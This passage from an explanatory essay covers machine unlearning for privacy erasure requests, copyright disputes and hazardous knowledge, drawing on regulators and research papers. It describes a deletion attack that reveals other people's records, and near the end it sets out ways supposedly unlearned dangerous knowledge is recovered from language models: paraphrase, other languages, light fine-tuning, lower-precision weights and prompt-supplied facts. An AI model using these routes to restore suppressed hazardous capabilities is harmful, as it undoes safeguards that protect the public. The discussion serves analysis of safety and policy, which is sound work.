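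The two papers agree on most of the substance, although they disagree about a word. Both recommend that researchers specify the problem they are solving and choose a reference and tests that fit it.

### Privacy requests

The right to erasure is one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). California's Consumer Privacy Act contains a right similar to the GDPR's. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad point out in *Forget Me Not?* (2026) that legislators traditionally wrote privacy laws with databases in mind, where deletion simply meant removing a record.

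How data subjects' rights apply to a trained model isn't settled. The French data protection authority, CNIL, cites a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* extends these rights to the model itself unless the model counts as anonymous.

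Cost partly determines what a provider must then do. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions", and its *AI and GDPR* accepts that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, providers can retrain periodically to satisfy many requests at once, and must use robust output filters or other measures if retraining would be disproportionate. CNIL therefore accepts, in some cases, a remedy that Yoon and colleagues would not call unlearning. Hutson and colleagues, however, argue that filters and approximate methods often fall short of strict legal standards such as the right to be forgotten.

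They also argue that a model can meet the retraining benchmark and still leave traces that allow someone to re-identify a person. They cite Chen and colleagues' before-and-after attack, which is good evidence of a danger in releasing both the original and retrained models but doesn't show that the retrained model alone contains the person's data.

The retrained model seems a reasonable standard for a request to remove one record, as long as the forget set is right. If a person wants everything about herself removed, the provider has to find all of it, including every way someone might have written her address. Retraining after deleting only one version would meet the mathematical definition, but the model could still learn her address from the others.

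Even with the right forget set, retraining can expose people who did not request deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a median. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and a service publishes the median, 40. Alice, who earns 60, has her record deleted. The service recomputes the median of the remaining four, taking the lower of the two middle values, and publishes 30, so Alice learns another person's salary.

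An exact median reveals somebody's data even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also look at tasks that a provider can perform once with differential privacy. In one of them, the provider publishes an approximate count of the values whose number of copies leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Suppose an attacker owns three copies of a value and has two of them deleted. If Bob's record also has that value, two copies now remain and the count goes up by one. If not, one copy remains and the count stays the same. Noise can hide a single change, but the attacker can repeat the attack for many combinations of values and reconstruct nearly all the other records.

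This version requires the attacker to own a very large number of records. For a specially designed task, Cohen and colleagues prove that the number needed can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the problem to the definition, which constrains the outputs themselves, although privacy depends on what they reveal. Cohen and colleagues propose an additional requirement that someone who sees the first model and then requests deletions should learn nothing more about the remaining data than the first model and the deleted values already reveal.

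### Copyright

In a copyright dispute, the right standard depends on the complaint. An author may object that a company trained on a novel without permission. The standard is then a model retrained without the novel, because that is what the company would have had if it had never used the book, including any loss of skill. As with the mathematical solutions, if the company only blocked quotations, it would keep the benefit of the training.

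If the complaint is that the model prints passages or draws a character, a retrained model may do the same. Reviews and fan sites in the retain set may quote the novel at length. Gray and Smith note that an image model trained entirely on non-copyrighted pictures may still be able to depict copyrighted characters. An output filter addresses this complaint more directly, but it does nothing about the use of the book in training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) examines such mismatches between legal aims and technical methods in US copyright law.

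Finding all the copies is difficult in practice. The experts at Gray and Smith's meeting thought a provider could train a classifier to find every long passage from the first Harry Potter book in a training set, but that doing the same for every copyrighted text might be infeasible. In July 2025, they agreed that most developers used filters and that none routinely used exact or approximate unlearning.

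### Hazardous knowledge

For dangerous knowledge, the retrained model is usually the wrong target. The aim is to keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, for example. A model retrained without a list of dangerous documents might still work out the missing steps from ordinary biology and chemistry. If so, an unlearning method could match the retrained model perfectly and leave the danger in place. It also does little harm if the unlearned model knows less about building such weapons than the retrained one.

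The forget set is also hard to define, because someone first has to decide what counts as dangerous. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a ban on bomb-making advice should cover only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and the training data doesn't determine the answer. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, measures how many questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats a model still answers correctly. It doesn't compare the model with a retrained one, and Yoon and colleagues classify what it measures as capability suppression.

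Even if a model scores low on such questions, the knowledge may still be recoverable. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which paraphrased questions, other languages, a little extra fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision brought back supposedly forgotten content. Users can also put the missing information into the prompt, a problem that Bogen and colleagues discuss and that no edit to the weights can prevent. Removing more knowledge can also weaken the model's other abilities. Gray and Smith's experts warned that deleting information about bioweapons could make a model worse at science in general, and even at writing essays.

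A retrained model would still be useful here for testing whether deleting the listed documents' influence from the original model is enough. If the retrained model can give dangerous help without having seen those documents, the developer will also need refusals, filters or restrictions on access.
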